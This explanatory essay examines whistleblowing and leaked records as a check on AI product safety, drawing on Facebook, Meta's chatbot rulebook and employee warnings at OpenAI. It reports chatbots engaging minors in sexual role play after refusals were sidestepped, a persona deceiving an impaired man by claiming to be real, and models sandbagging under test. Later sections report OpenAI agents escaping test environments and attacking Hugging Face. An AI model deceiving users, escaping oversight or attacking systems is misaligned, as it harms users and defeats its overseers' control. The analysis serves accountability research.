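# Whistleblowing and leaked documents as a check on AI product safety decisions

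## What insiders can reveal about AI safety decisions

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by a current or former insider to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. It is one of the few ways the public can learn how artificial intelligence (AI) companies make safety decisions. A company that builds a chatbot decides what the product may do, which risks are acceptable at release and which fixes can wait. Staff record these decisions in rulebooks, test reports and messages that customers never see and regulators rarely do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, found that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

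### Whistleblowing and leaking

Definitions of whistleblowing tend to be broader than the laws that protect it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) uses one that covers "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices". The last two categories matter in AI because risky conduct may break no law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. An employee who reports this is a whistleblower in the ordinary sense but may not have made a protected disclosure, which is a report that the law forbids punishing because the person, the subject and the recipient all fall within the statute. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, legal threats or other penalties imposed because of a disclosure.

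A leak is the unauthorised disclosure of confidential material to an outsider, usually a reporter. Some leaks are also whistleblowing, such as when an engineer gives a newspaper a risk review that managers ignored. An engineer who passes on a new model's launch date for fun is only leaking, while one who takes the ignored risk review to the board of directors is blowing the whistle without leaking. People who handle disclosures need to distinguish the two because a company can truthfully call someone a leaker and still have a safety problem.

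### The three routes

A disclosure can go to someone inside the company, to a public authority, or to the press and public. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), its general law on whistleblowers, calls these internal reporting, external reporting and public disclosure. The directive requires member states to encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the matter effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation, but also lets people report directly to an authority.

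The routes differ in what the recipient can do. A manager or board can stop a launch the same day, but may also have approved it. A regulator can often demand further documents and keep them confidential, but only on subjects within its powers. A reporter can't compel anyone to act, but can publicize the disclosure, which may move people who ignored earlier reports. Legislators are public officials, like regulators, but they often work in open hearings, so what they are told may become public. Many disclosures use more than one route, in sequence or at once.

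### What testing shows and what only records show

Outsiders can learn a lot about a chatbot without inside help by opening an account, typing in requests and recording the answers. Red-teaming is a more organised version of this, in which a group acts as an adversary and looks for inputs that produce harmful results. Some companies give special access to outside evaluators, independent organisations that test their models or investigate their incidents. Bommasani and colleagues argue that no company team can match the strengths of independent testing, which can draw on thousands of willing people with more varied backgrounds and no commercial tie to the developer. It can also find faults that the developer doesn't know about and that internal documents therefore couldn't reveal.

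A failed search for faults is only weak evidence that a model is safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the results of red-teaming vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attempts and the tools the model can use. Teams with little access or money often miss bugs. Models are also increasingly likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it. Outsiders cannot test some models at all, because companies run them only for their own research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could manipulate safety research.

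An outside test can show that a chatbot gives a harmful answer, but it can't show what part the company's decisions played. Suppose a tester tells a chatbot that she has an eating disorder, asks for a diet, and receives a plan for 500 calories a day. The company may never have considered such a case, it may have had a rule against the answer and a safeguard that failed, or it may have had a written rule allowing the answer, adopted after a review in which a doctor objected. The transcript would be the same in all three cases, though the fault and the remedy would differ. To tell them apart, an outsider needs to know what the company permitted, who approved it, what warnings they had received, and when.

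The tobacco industry is the standard precedent. By the 1950s, independent scientists had produced strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, without relying on company documents. Internal documents later revealed, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, that the manufacturers' own research had confirmed the danger while they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. Much of this came out through litigation. In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side can compel the other to hand over documents, so outsiders can obtain them without an insider's help. But discovery is available only after someone has sued, and it is hard to sue without knowing what happened.

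### The main kinds of record

The most important records in AI disclosures are content standards, risk reviews, test results, emails and meeting notes. Content standards are a company's written rules on which chatbot outputs staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. Reuters obtained such a document for its August 2025 report on Meta.

| Record | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
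| Content standards | What the company permitted on the date of that version, and who approved it if the document lists names | How often the chatbot produced such outputs, or whether its training followed the rules |
| Risk reviews | Which dangers staff foresaw, how they rated them and what fixes they proposed | That the rating was right; careful reviewers list remote dangers too |
| Test results, including user research | What the company measured and when it had the numbers | How the product behaves outside the test, or, in most surveys, what caused a harm |
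| Emails and chat messages | That a named person received a warning on a given day, and any written reply | The company's settled view; the sender may be wrong, and the answer may have come by phone |
| Meeting notes | Who attended, which options they discussed and what they decided | The full reasoning, since the note-taker chooses what to write down |

Readers of a leaked document need to know its date and status. Otherwise they may mistake a draft that nobody adopted for company policy, or a rule withdrawn a year ago for a current one. The most persuasive disclosures join several records into a sequence, such as a test result from before the launch, an email forwarding it to an executive, and a note of the meeting at which that executive approved the launch anyway. Without the email, it would be unclear whether the executive had seen the result.

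Sometimes no document records a company's decision to accept a risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that AI companies often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, through policies and practices. A whistleblower at such a company may have hundreds of genuine files and still be unable to show when anyone chose to accept the danger.

### Why companies keep the records private

Some of this secrecy is plainly justified. A red-team report that lists working attacks is useful to attackers until the company fixes the flaws, user research can contain personal data, and competitors would like to see almost all of this material. Bommasani and colleagues accept these concerns but think companies could disclose far more before running into them. They cite a 2024 index of fourteen major developers, in which developers averaged 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks and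 15% for transparency about their models' effects in the world.

Trade secret law supports the habit of secrecy. Under the test that Katyal sets out, the law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has economic value because the public doesn't know it, and its owner takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. The test applies whether or not the information concerns a danger to the public. Katyal also points to a circularity in the case of software. Nobody can tell whether code qualifies as a trade secret without seeing it, so most companies simply assert that it does.

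Contracts also restrict what employees can say. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them from revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids them from criticising the company, even with public information. Non-disparagement agreements can still apply after an employee leaves.

Few people could also explain the evidence. A score on a safety test means little to a reader who doesn't know how the testers prompted the model or which safeguards they had switched off. Most people who do know work for the company, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) gives two reasons why they may keep quiet about misconduct: loyalty that conflicts with their own values, and fear of retaliation.

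Governments have begun to require some reporting, mainly from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, which several laws define by the computing power used. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all involve private reports to regulators, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. These reports focus on the largest dangers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain listed kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that harms its users one at a time would probably fall outside that definition, however many users it had.

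### Frances Haugen and Facebook

The best-known model for a technology disclosure is Frances Haugen's at Facebook. She joined the company in 2019 as a product manager and worked on civic misinformation, then on counter-espionage. Before leaving in May 2021, she secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories from them that September. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, as CBS News reported in *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. They also shared documents with the attorneys general of several states, including California, Vermont and Tennessee, according to KSL's *Whistleblower says Facebook put profit before reining in hate speech*. In October, Haugen revealed her identity on television and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

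The complaints about Facebook, including one on teenagers' mental health, went to the SEC, a financial regulator, on the reasoning that a publicly traded company must not mislead its investors. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reviewed all eight complaints and found that each compares what the company knew internally with what it said publicly. One cites Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that he did not believe the platform harmed children, alongside internal research in which teenage girls reported that Instagram made eating problems or thoughts of suicide worse. The complaint argues that investors would care because parents who knew of the research might keep their children off the platform, which would reduce advertising revenue. No regulator was clearly responsible for the social harm, but presenting it as a question of misleading investors meant that the SEC could investigate,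 although it had no obligation to.

Haugen's explanation of why the documents mattered applies almost unchanged to AI. In her *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she compared Facebook's regulators to a transport department that regulates cars by watching them drive down the highway and cannot crash-test them. In her *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021), she told a House subcommittee that outside experts had already discovered the harms, and "now we have the evidence to prove it".

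That last claim was too strong, at least for teenagers. The most quoted slide carried the headline "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, replied as Facebook's head of research that the figure covered only girls who had already reported body image issues, that some of the research drew on just 40 teenagers, and that none of it measured causes. Raychoudhury had an obvious interest in saying so, but independent researchers raised similar doubts. NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) traced the body-image finding to 150 respondents. Reports that 6% of American and 13% of British teenagers blamed Instagram for suicidal thoughts came down to 16 people in a survey of more than 2,500. (NPR disclosed that Facebook was among its financial supporters.)

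Facebook boasted of proactively removing over 90% of the hate speech it identified, but according to internal records, it removed as little as 3–5% of all hate speech. These figures could both be true because the first counts only the hate speech Facebook identified. Just Security found them hard to compare for this reason, and because the underlying documents were not yet public. The complaint is still serious, since someone who heard only the 90% figure would badly misjudge how much hate speech remained.

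So the slides are poor evidence that Instagram damages teenagers, but much better evidence that Facebook's researchers had told colleagues that some girls blamed the product. A critic who wants to show concealment needs only the second point, but should claim no more. Facebook also objected that Haugen had never worked on child safety or Instagram. That fairly limits her own testimony on those subjects, but doesn't affect whether the documents were genuine. Facebook effectively settled that question on September 29, when it gave Congress the two main research decks and published them with annotations. NPR's figure of 150 respondents comes from those annotations, which Facebook wrote only after the leak.

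## How Reuters used Meta's internal chatbot rules

On August 14, 2025, Reuters published two stories about chatbots from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Both relied on an internal rulebook called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The rulebook recorded what Meta was prepared to let a product do, whereas Haugen's slides had recorded what researchers learned about a product after its release. Jeff Horwitz, who reported both stories, later shared the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting with his colleague Engen Tham for work that included them. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints both stories.

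### What testers had already found

Wall Street Journal reporters had begun testing Meta's chatbots months earlier, in January 2025, without access to the company's internal rules. They held hundreds of conversations, some through accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), published that April, described sexual role play with users who had said they were under 18. Both Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and user-built bots on Meta's platforms took part. Meta AI often refused at first or changed the subject, but testers could regularly get around this by asking it to return to the previous scene.

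The campaign group ParentsTogether Action ran a much smaller test. Its *Parent Advisory* (2025) describes one conversation, in which a researcher posed as a 14-year-old planning to meet an adult she had met online. Meta AI encouraged her to go, then played the part of her 24-year-old date. The business magazine Fast Company had separately reported that some of Meta's sexually suggestive bots resembled children.

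Meta told the Journal that the newspaper's scenario was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The objection has some merit, because the testers were trying to make the bots misbehave, and a few hundred such conversations are weak evidence of what an ordinary teenager would encounter. Meta still stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role play and sharply limited explicit audio conversations in celebrities' voices. In the days before publication, though, the Journal found that Meta AI often still allowed romantic scenarios with users who said they were underage.

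The Journal also had help from insiders, and began testing the bots only after hearing of their concerns. People who had worked on the bots told the paper that Meta had exempted romantic role play from its ban on explicit content, after pressure from Mark Zuckerberg to make the bots more engaging. Staff had warned that this would give underage users access to bots that would engage in sexual fantasy. One employee wrote in an internal note that the AI had broken its rules within a few prompts during red-teaming, even when the user claimed to be 13.

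This was already evidence about Meta's decisions as well as its bots' behaviour. But most of it came from people the Journal did not name, and a Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards, so readers had to choose whom to believe. Within days, members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg asking for documents on how Meta had made its decisions.

### What the rulebook permitted

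"GenAI: Content Risk Standards" was more than 200 pages long. It set the content standards for the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's generative AI, and covered Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

Much of the guidance consisted of sample requests, each with an acceptable response and often an unacceptable one. The writers cautioned that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the rules set a minimum standard rather than describing the chatbot Meta hoped to build. Still, a contractor who disapproved of a flirtatious reply to a child would presumably have had no grounds for marking it as a violation.

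The table gives the main examples and limits that Reuters reported.

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic or sensual conversation; praise of a child's attractiveness | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech in general |
| False claims about real people | An article alleging that a living British royal has a sexually transmitted infection, with a statement that this is untrue | The same article without the statement |
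| Health | The false claim that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals | Definitive advice, in words such as "I recommend" |
| Sexualised images of public figures | A picture of Taylor Swift holding an enormous fish, in reply to a request for a topless one | The topless picture |
| Violence between children | A boy punching a girl in the face | A realistic picture of one girl impaling another |
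| Violence against adults | A man threatening a woman with a chainsaw; an elderly person being punched or kicked | The chainsaw attack itself; death or gore |

The passages on children were the most serious. One rule made it acceptable to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The examples included dialogue in which a bot leads a minor to a bed during romantic role play, and a compliment on the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The limit at age 13 prohibited only language that presented a younger child as sexually desirable. The rule on romantic conversation, as Reuters quoted it, had no minimum age. The limit also didn't protect teenagers aged 13 to 17, although another passage may have. Meta's AI products were officially open only to people aged 13 and over, so the eight-year-old in the example should not have been using them.

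On race, the rulebook banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of legally protected characteristics such as race and religion. Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' rules on speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material. She said a platform that lets a user post something offensive is in a different position from a company whose own product writes it. The law on what a company's product writes is unsettled, but she thought the moral difference was clear.

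Under the health rules, a bot could not recommend a treatment but could make a false statement about one. According to the document, this was because Meta had no policy requiring information to be accurate. A patient could easily take the claim about crystals as advice, whatever its wording. Meta did put a general notice at the start of chats that information might be inaccurate.

The sections on images are easier to defend. Any company that offers an image generator has to decide how much violence it will depict, and a rulebook written to settle hard cases will contain unpleasant ones. Meta's rules prohibited fulfilling requests for a naked Taylor Swift, and the fish was a joking way to turn down a similar request. The chainsaw picture is debatable, but a reasonable person could have allowed it. It is much harder to see what hard case required Meta to allow romantic conversation with children,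 since the company could have refused it to every child without taking anything away from adults.

### From the document to the story

Reuters wrote that it had "seen" and reviewed the document, without explaining how it got access. In early August, it asked Meta about specific passages. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, so Reuters could report its contents as fact and people could debate what they meant.

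Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, then told Reuters that the company had removed the passages that let chatbots flirt and engage in romantic role play with children, and was still revising the document. Meta had not changed other passages that Reuters had raised, including those that allowed bots to give false information and engage in romantic role play with adults. Meta had no comment on the examples about race, the British royal, Taylor Swift or violence, and it declined to provide the updated rules.

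Asking Meta about the rules before publishing gave the company time to edit them before anyone else read them. Reuters therefore published the old wording and reported that Meta had removed it, and when. Without the timing, Meta could have truthfully said that the worst passages were no longer in force, and readers might have assumed that the company had found the problem itself.

Meta first edited the guidelines after the reporter asked about them, but before Reuters published its report. In a September letter to Zuckerberg, Democratic senator Markey (2025) said Meta had not revised them until the report made them public. The actual sequence is slightly better for Meta, but on either account the company acted only when an outsider had the text.

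Readers could not verify the removal Meta described. Stone's statement was specific enough to check, but doing so would have required the new version of the rules. Someone who leaks a company's rules in a similar case can expect the same difficulty, since the company controls every later version.

### Was it an error?

Stone said the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said that such conversations with children should never have been allowed, and that Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised role play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently.

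This is hard to accept as it stands, because staff from three parts of the company, including lawyers and the chief ethicist, are on record as approving the document. The passages included a general rule, sample dialogue and a limit at a particular age, and whoever wrote the limit had evidently thought about how a chatbot should talk to children of different ages. If the Journal's sources were right, staff had also warned Meta about romantic role play and minors well before Reuters asked about it.

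The approvals covered more than 200 pages, so they do not establish that the chief ethicist, or anyone else, read the example about the eight-year-old and agreed to it. A reviewer might have approved the general scheme and skimmed the examples, or somebody might have added examples after the review. Markey asked Meta how it had produced the document, how it added examples and who approved them. The answers would show whether Meta reviewed the examples carelessly or allowed them deliberately.

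I think Stone's statement is most likely true but does little to help Meta. A company can have a general policy against sexualising children and a working rulebook that contradicts it. The people training the chatbots were using the rulebook, so a better rule in another document would not have changed how they judged a reply.

The rulebook shows that Meta permitted inappropriate interactions with minors, but it contains no evidence that anyone wanted to normalise them. Some critics went further than this evidence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted an advocate who called the rules "a system designed to normalize inappropriate interactions with minors". Current and former employees gave Reuters a more ordinary explanation, that Meta wanted people to use the chatbots more. Two of them said Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for introducing digital companions too cautiously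 and had complained that safety restrictions made the bots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

Later evidence has made it less plausible that the rulebook's wording was a simple mistake. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* describes internal messages from a January 2026 court filing by New Mexico. In them, safety staff objected to chatbots built for romantic and sexual companionship and were particularly concerned about users under 18. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking documents, and the filing included no messages written by Zuckerberg. But even a selective set of messages can show that somebody raised the issue. It remains unclear how the company got from those objections to the wording in the rulebook.

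### What the document added to the tests

After the Journal's story, Meta could still blame the testers. That became much harder once Reuters reported that the company's own rules listed romantic conversation with a child as acceptable, with no mention of a user who spends hours manipulating the bot. The transcripts had left open whether the bot's romantic replies broke Meta's rules, and the document showed that they did not. The more graphic scenes that the Journal recorded may still have resulted from a failed safeguard, since Meta maintained that it prohibited sexualised role play with minors.

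The document also showed that Meta's earlier response was incomplete. In April, the company changed how Meta AI behaved for accounts registered to minors, but the passages on children were still in the rulebook in August. Repeating the tests might have shown that the chatbot had improved, but not that the people training it still had instructions to tolerate the old behaviour.

Nobody had been testing for most of the other problems. The Journal and ParentsTogether Action were looking for sexual conversations with minors, so they would have had little reason to ask about treating colon cancer with crystals. Because a rulebook covers whatever its writers thought worth covering, readers can find problems in it that no tester has thought of. They can also see what the writers left out, although a missing rule may exist in another document.

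Parents had particular reason to want this information, because Meta's guide for parents, quoted by the Journal, assured them that its AI tools were available to everyone and came with guidelines on what a model could and could not produce. Parents had no way to read those guidelines. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called documents like this one some of the best documentation of how such systems can be expected to behave. He understood why Meta had kept it confidential, but wanted AI companies to be more open about these decisions. Meta could fairly worry that a full list of examples would help people look for ways around its rules, but that is a much stronger reason to withhold some of the examples than to withhold the basic rule on romantic conversations with children.

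The tests are still better evidence than the rules of what the chatbots actually did. Training controls a model imperfectly, so a chatbot may rarely do something its makers permit and often do something they forbid. Finding out how often bots flirted with children would have required Meta's logs or a representative sample of conversations, which neither the Journal nor Reuters had. Reuters also gave no date for the version of the rules it saw or for their approval, so it is hard to match the rules to the tests the Journal began in January.

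Reuters did not identify the person who supplied the document or describe that person's motives. The source may have been an employee whose internal complaints had failed, in which case the disclosure was whistleblowing as well as a leak, or may equally have been someone with a grudge. The motive would matter if the person later claimed legal protection, but it has little bearing on the contents, because Meta confirmed that the document was real.

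### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

The second Reuters story was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey who had lost some of his mental abilities after a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. On Facebook Messenger, he began talking to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had developed from an earlier one made with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. The chatbot told him it had romantic feelings for him, repeatedly assured him that it was real, and invited him to an apartment in New York, giving him an address and a door code. On the evening of March 25, 2025, he set off to catch a train, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

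His family gave Reuters the transcript, which was only about a thousand words long. He had told the chatbot about his stroke and confusion, and he never expressed a wish for romantic role play. A notice at the top warned that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type beneath the persona's name, close to a blue tick like the one Meta uses to mark profiles as authentic.

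Reuters then compared the transcript with the rulebook and found no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. Four months after the death, a reporter tried Meta's personas and found that they still made romantic advances and often suggested meeting in person. Big sis Billie proposed a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

Together, the transcript, the rulebook and the test were stronger evidence than the transcript or the rulebook alone. The transcript showed what had happened to one man, the rulebook suggested that no rule had forbidden it, and the test showed that it could happen again. They do not prove that the chatbot legally caused his death. He died from a fall, and his family had tried all day to keep him at home. But he made the journey because the chatbot invited him, and his daughter thought he probably would not have gone if it had not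 claimed to be real. Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people.

The two stories also had different effects on the rules. Meta removed the passages on romance with children after a reporter asked a few questions, but it still had the provision on romantic role play with adults when the stories were published. An age limit would not have protected Wongbandue, who was an adult.

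### The revised rules

About two weeks after the stories, Meta announced what its spokesperson Stephanie Otway called "interim changes". Its chatbots would stop discussing self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and romantic or sexual subjects with teenagers, and would direct them to professional help when these came up. According to The Decoder (2025), a news site that covers AI, Otway admitted that the previous guidelines had been inadequate. This went further than Stone's first reply because it acknowledged a problem with the guidelines themselves, not just with erroneous examples that could be deleted.

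When Reuters reported in late August on flirtatious bots that imitated celebrities, Stone again said that the material on romantic conversations with children had been an error and that Meta was still revising the document, according to The Daily Star's *Meta used Taylor Swift, other celebs’ likenesses for flirty AI, Reuters finds*.

The public learned more about the new rules in September, again through a reporter with internal documents. Business Insider obtained updated guidelines that Meta's contractors were reportedly using to train the chatbots, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*. The guidelines prohibited content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. According to TechBriefly (2025), which summarised the same report, they also barred the chatbots from giving minors advice about intimacy, and from romantic role play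 if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one.

These guidelines reversed the rule on children that Reuters had found. They also closed a gap the Journal had reported in April, which still let adults hold romantic conversations with bots that played high-school students. The guidelines support Stone's claim that Meta had changed its position, but they do not show when it did so or whether the chatbots complied. Ortutay (2025) reported in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* that Meta announced parental controls in October. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

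## Raising a safety concern inside the company

Well before Reuters obtained Meta's rules, some of the company's staff had objected to romantic chatbots that minors could use. Insiders often tell someone at work first, and for good reasons. A colleague may know something that settles the worry, and an internal report gives no trade secrets to outsiders. But the person who receives the report may be under pressure to meet a launch date.

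### Writing a report someone can act on

"I'm worried that we're rushing the tests" is easy to agree with and easy to forget. A manager can do much more with a note like this, from an imaginary engineer at an AI company:

> On Monday we start testing the new model's hacking skills on machines that can reach the internet. Nobody will read the logs until Friday. We promised live monitoring for these tests in our published safety framework. In March the last model got out of its test environment and we didn't notice for two days. If this one gets out, it could attack another company before we know. Can we cut the connection, or put someone on the logs, before Monday? If not, who is accepting the risk?

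The note concerns a decision that the manager can still change, and gives a deadline for changing it. Its facts take a few minutes to check. If the engineer got one wrong, perhaps because another team already watches the logs, she will find out quickly and with little harm to anyone. Her last question is useful even if the manager refuses everything else, because the answer would put on record who accepted the risk.

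In the sentence about the framework, the engineer alleges that the company has broken a public promise, and perhaps the law. Without that sentence, she would only be disagreeing with her manager about how much monitoring is enough, which her manager is entitled to decide. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. An employee who can point to a breach therefore has a complaint under the statute without having to show that a catastrophe is likely. But many company promises are vague, and alleging a breach that the wording doesn't clearly support gives the reader an excuse to dismiss the rest of the note.

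The engineer also needs a dated record of whom she told and what they answered. The evidence itself is usually safest on the company's systems. If she emails test results to a personal account, she may break her non-disclosure agreement and give the company a reason to discipline her that has nothing to do with safety. She can cite documents by title and date without copying them. If her manager answers in person, she can send a short email afterwards confirming what they agreed. But she will lose access to all of this if the company dismisses her, so it is worth asking a lawyer early what she may lawfully write down at home.

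### Choosing whom to tell

The possible recipients differ in how independent they are of the decision, what they can do about it, and how likely the person raising the concern is to be identified. The table gives general tendencies, but a particular company may be organised differently.

| Recipient | Independence | Power | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Low, especially if the manager is responsible for the launch | High over the team's own work, low beyond it | Certain |
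| Safety team | Moderate; it often answers to the same executives | Can test the claim, but can block a release only if company rules allow it | High, since reports normally carry a name |
| Legal department | Low; its client is the company | Can stop unlawful conduct, and can also tell the employee to keep quiet | High |
| Anonymous hotline | Depends on who reads the reports | None of its own | Lower, but the details may give the author away |
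| Internal audit | High if it reports to the board | Can examine records and take findings to directors | Moderate |
| Board | High for outside directors, low for executives with a seat | Can overrule anyone in the company | High, unless the report arrives anonymously |

A company lawyer may take an employee's safety report very seriously, but owes a duty to the company and is not advising the employee personally. In the US, legal privilege can also cover their conversation and keep it out of discovery in a later lawsuit.

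Anonymity also has drawbacks. If only four people know that nobody reads the logs until Friday, an anonymous complaint about it has only four possible sources. Leaving out that detail would better protect the engineer who wrote it but make the report nearly useless. Investigators also can't ask an anonymous person follow-up questions unless the reporting system lets both sides exchange messages.

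Directors have the most power, but they usually meet only a few times a year and rely on executives for much of what they know. Employees may also not know which body to approach. When three safety researchers protested against their dismissal from OpenAI in October 2026, they addressed their letter to its Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, all three bodies were responsible for overseeing safety.

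### The anonymous channel in SB 53

California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to give "covered employees" a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer counts as large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

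A covered employee can use the channel to report a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act's transparency rules, which include the duty to follow the published framework. She only has to believe in good faith that her information points to one of these. (The Act's protection against retaliation has a stricter test, reasonable cause, so a report can be good enough for the channel and still leave its author exposed.)

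The company must then update the employee every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. If she reported anonymously, this requires a two-way messaging system. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. This duty does not cover sharing with an officer or director she has accused of wrongdoing. However, the wording does not forbid the company from showing that person the report, so a careful employee would ask who will see it before naming anyone.

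These rules deal fairly well with complaints that would otherwise be ignored. The employee who raised the concern learns whether anyone is investigating, and directors can't easily claim later that nobody told them. The rules are much less useful when a product is about to launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* describes how OpenAI fitted the safety tests for a 2024 model into one week. If an employee had reported a problem on the first day of that week through a channel like SB 53's, the directors might have read about it almost three months later. The channel provisions also set no deadline for finishing an investigation and don't require the company to delay a release while it investigates.

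An employee troubled by Meta's rules on romantic conversation with children would probably have had no right to raise that concern through the channel, which covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of the Act's transparency rules. Companies can choose to accept other concerns through their channels.

Outsiders will learn little about how much employees use these channels. From January 2027, the state's attorney general must publish anonymised totals of the employee reports the office has reviewed, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Those totals will not include reports that never leave the company.

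### Company policies and the evidence on hotlines

Some companies promised their own reporting channels before SB 53. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, and in October it published its policy on raising concerns. In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy, and a route to the board for complaints about that officer.

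In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies on safety and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. OpenAI received an overall grade of C, and Anthropic received the highest, a C+. Publishing a policy is valuable because employees can read it before they need it, and outsiders can compare it with what the company later does. But a grade for a written policy is very weak evidence of how executives will respond to an unwelcome report.

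The best evidence that internal hotlines do some good comes from other industries. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million internal reports from US public companies, using data from a hotline provider. They found that companies whose employees made more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits later and pay less to settle them. A lack of reports is therefore not very reassuring, since it may mean that employees don't trust the hotline.

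This is a correlation, and a company that encourages reports may be better run in other ways that keep it out of court. The study also measured companies' legal trouble, which is only loosely related to public harm, and its data predate ChatGPT. The study gives AI companies a reason to want more internal reports, but it can't be used to estimate how many dangerous launches a hotline would prevent.

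### The warnings at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to gauge how advanced they were or to keep them secure. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) drew on those messages. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

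The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not realise models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed in July that unknown AI models had hacked it. The employees had warned about a failure much like this. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, since a company can see a model escape and still be too slow to stop it, but OpenAI would probably not have had to learn of the attack from Hugging Face.

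The emails were part of a longer series of complaints. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times story, the two employees said that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company had ignored them or acted too slowly each time. Employees also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. If so, an employee who took a concern about monitoring straight to Altman would have bypassed the people who usually made those decisions.

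A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them. He acknowledged that the company needed to improve its safety practices faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development. Nobody disputes that the channels existed. The two employees reached top executives, who heard the concern and answered it, but put the schedule first. A better hotline would not have changed that decision unless it had brought the refusal to someone with less at stake in the launch, such as an outside director.

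In fairness to the executives, leaders of a large AI company must receive many warnings, and people remember the ones that came before a disaster. But the employees wrote their emails before the attacks, so their warnings were not hindsight. The only evidence that nothing changed afterwards is the employees' own account.

OpenAI had prioritized launch dates before. During the hurried 2024 tests, staff expected the model to pass but still complained that the company was treating its new safety protocol as an afterthought, according to the Sun Journal.

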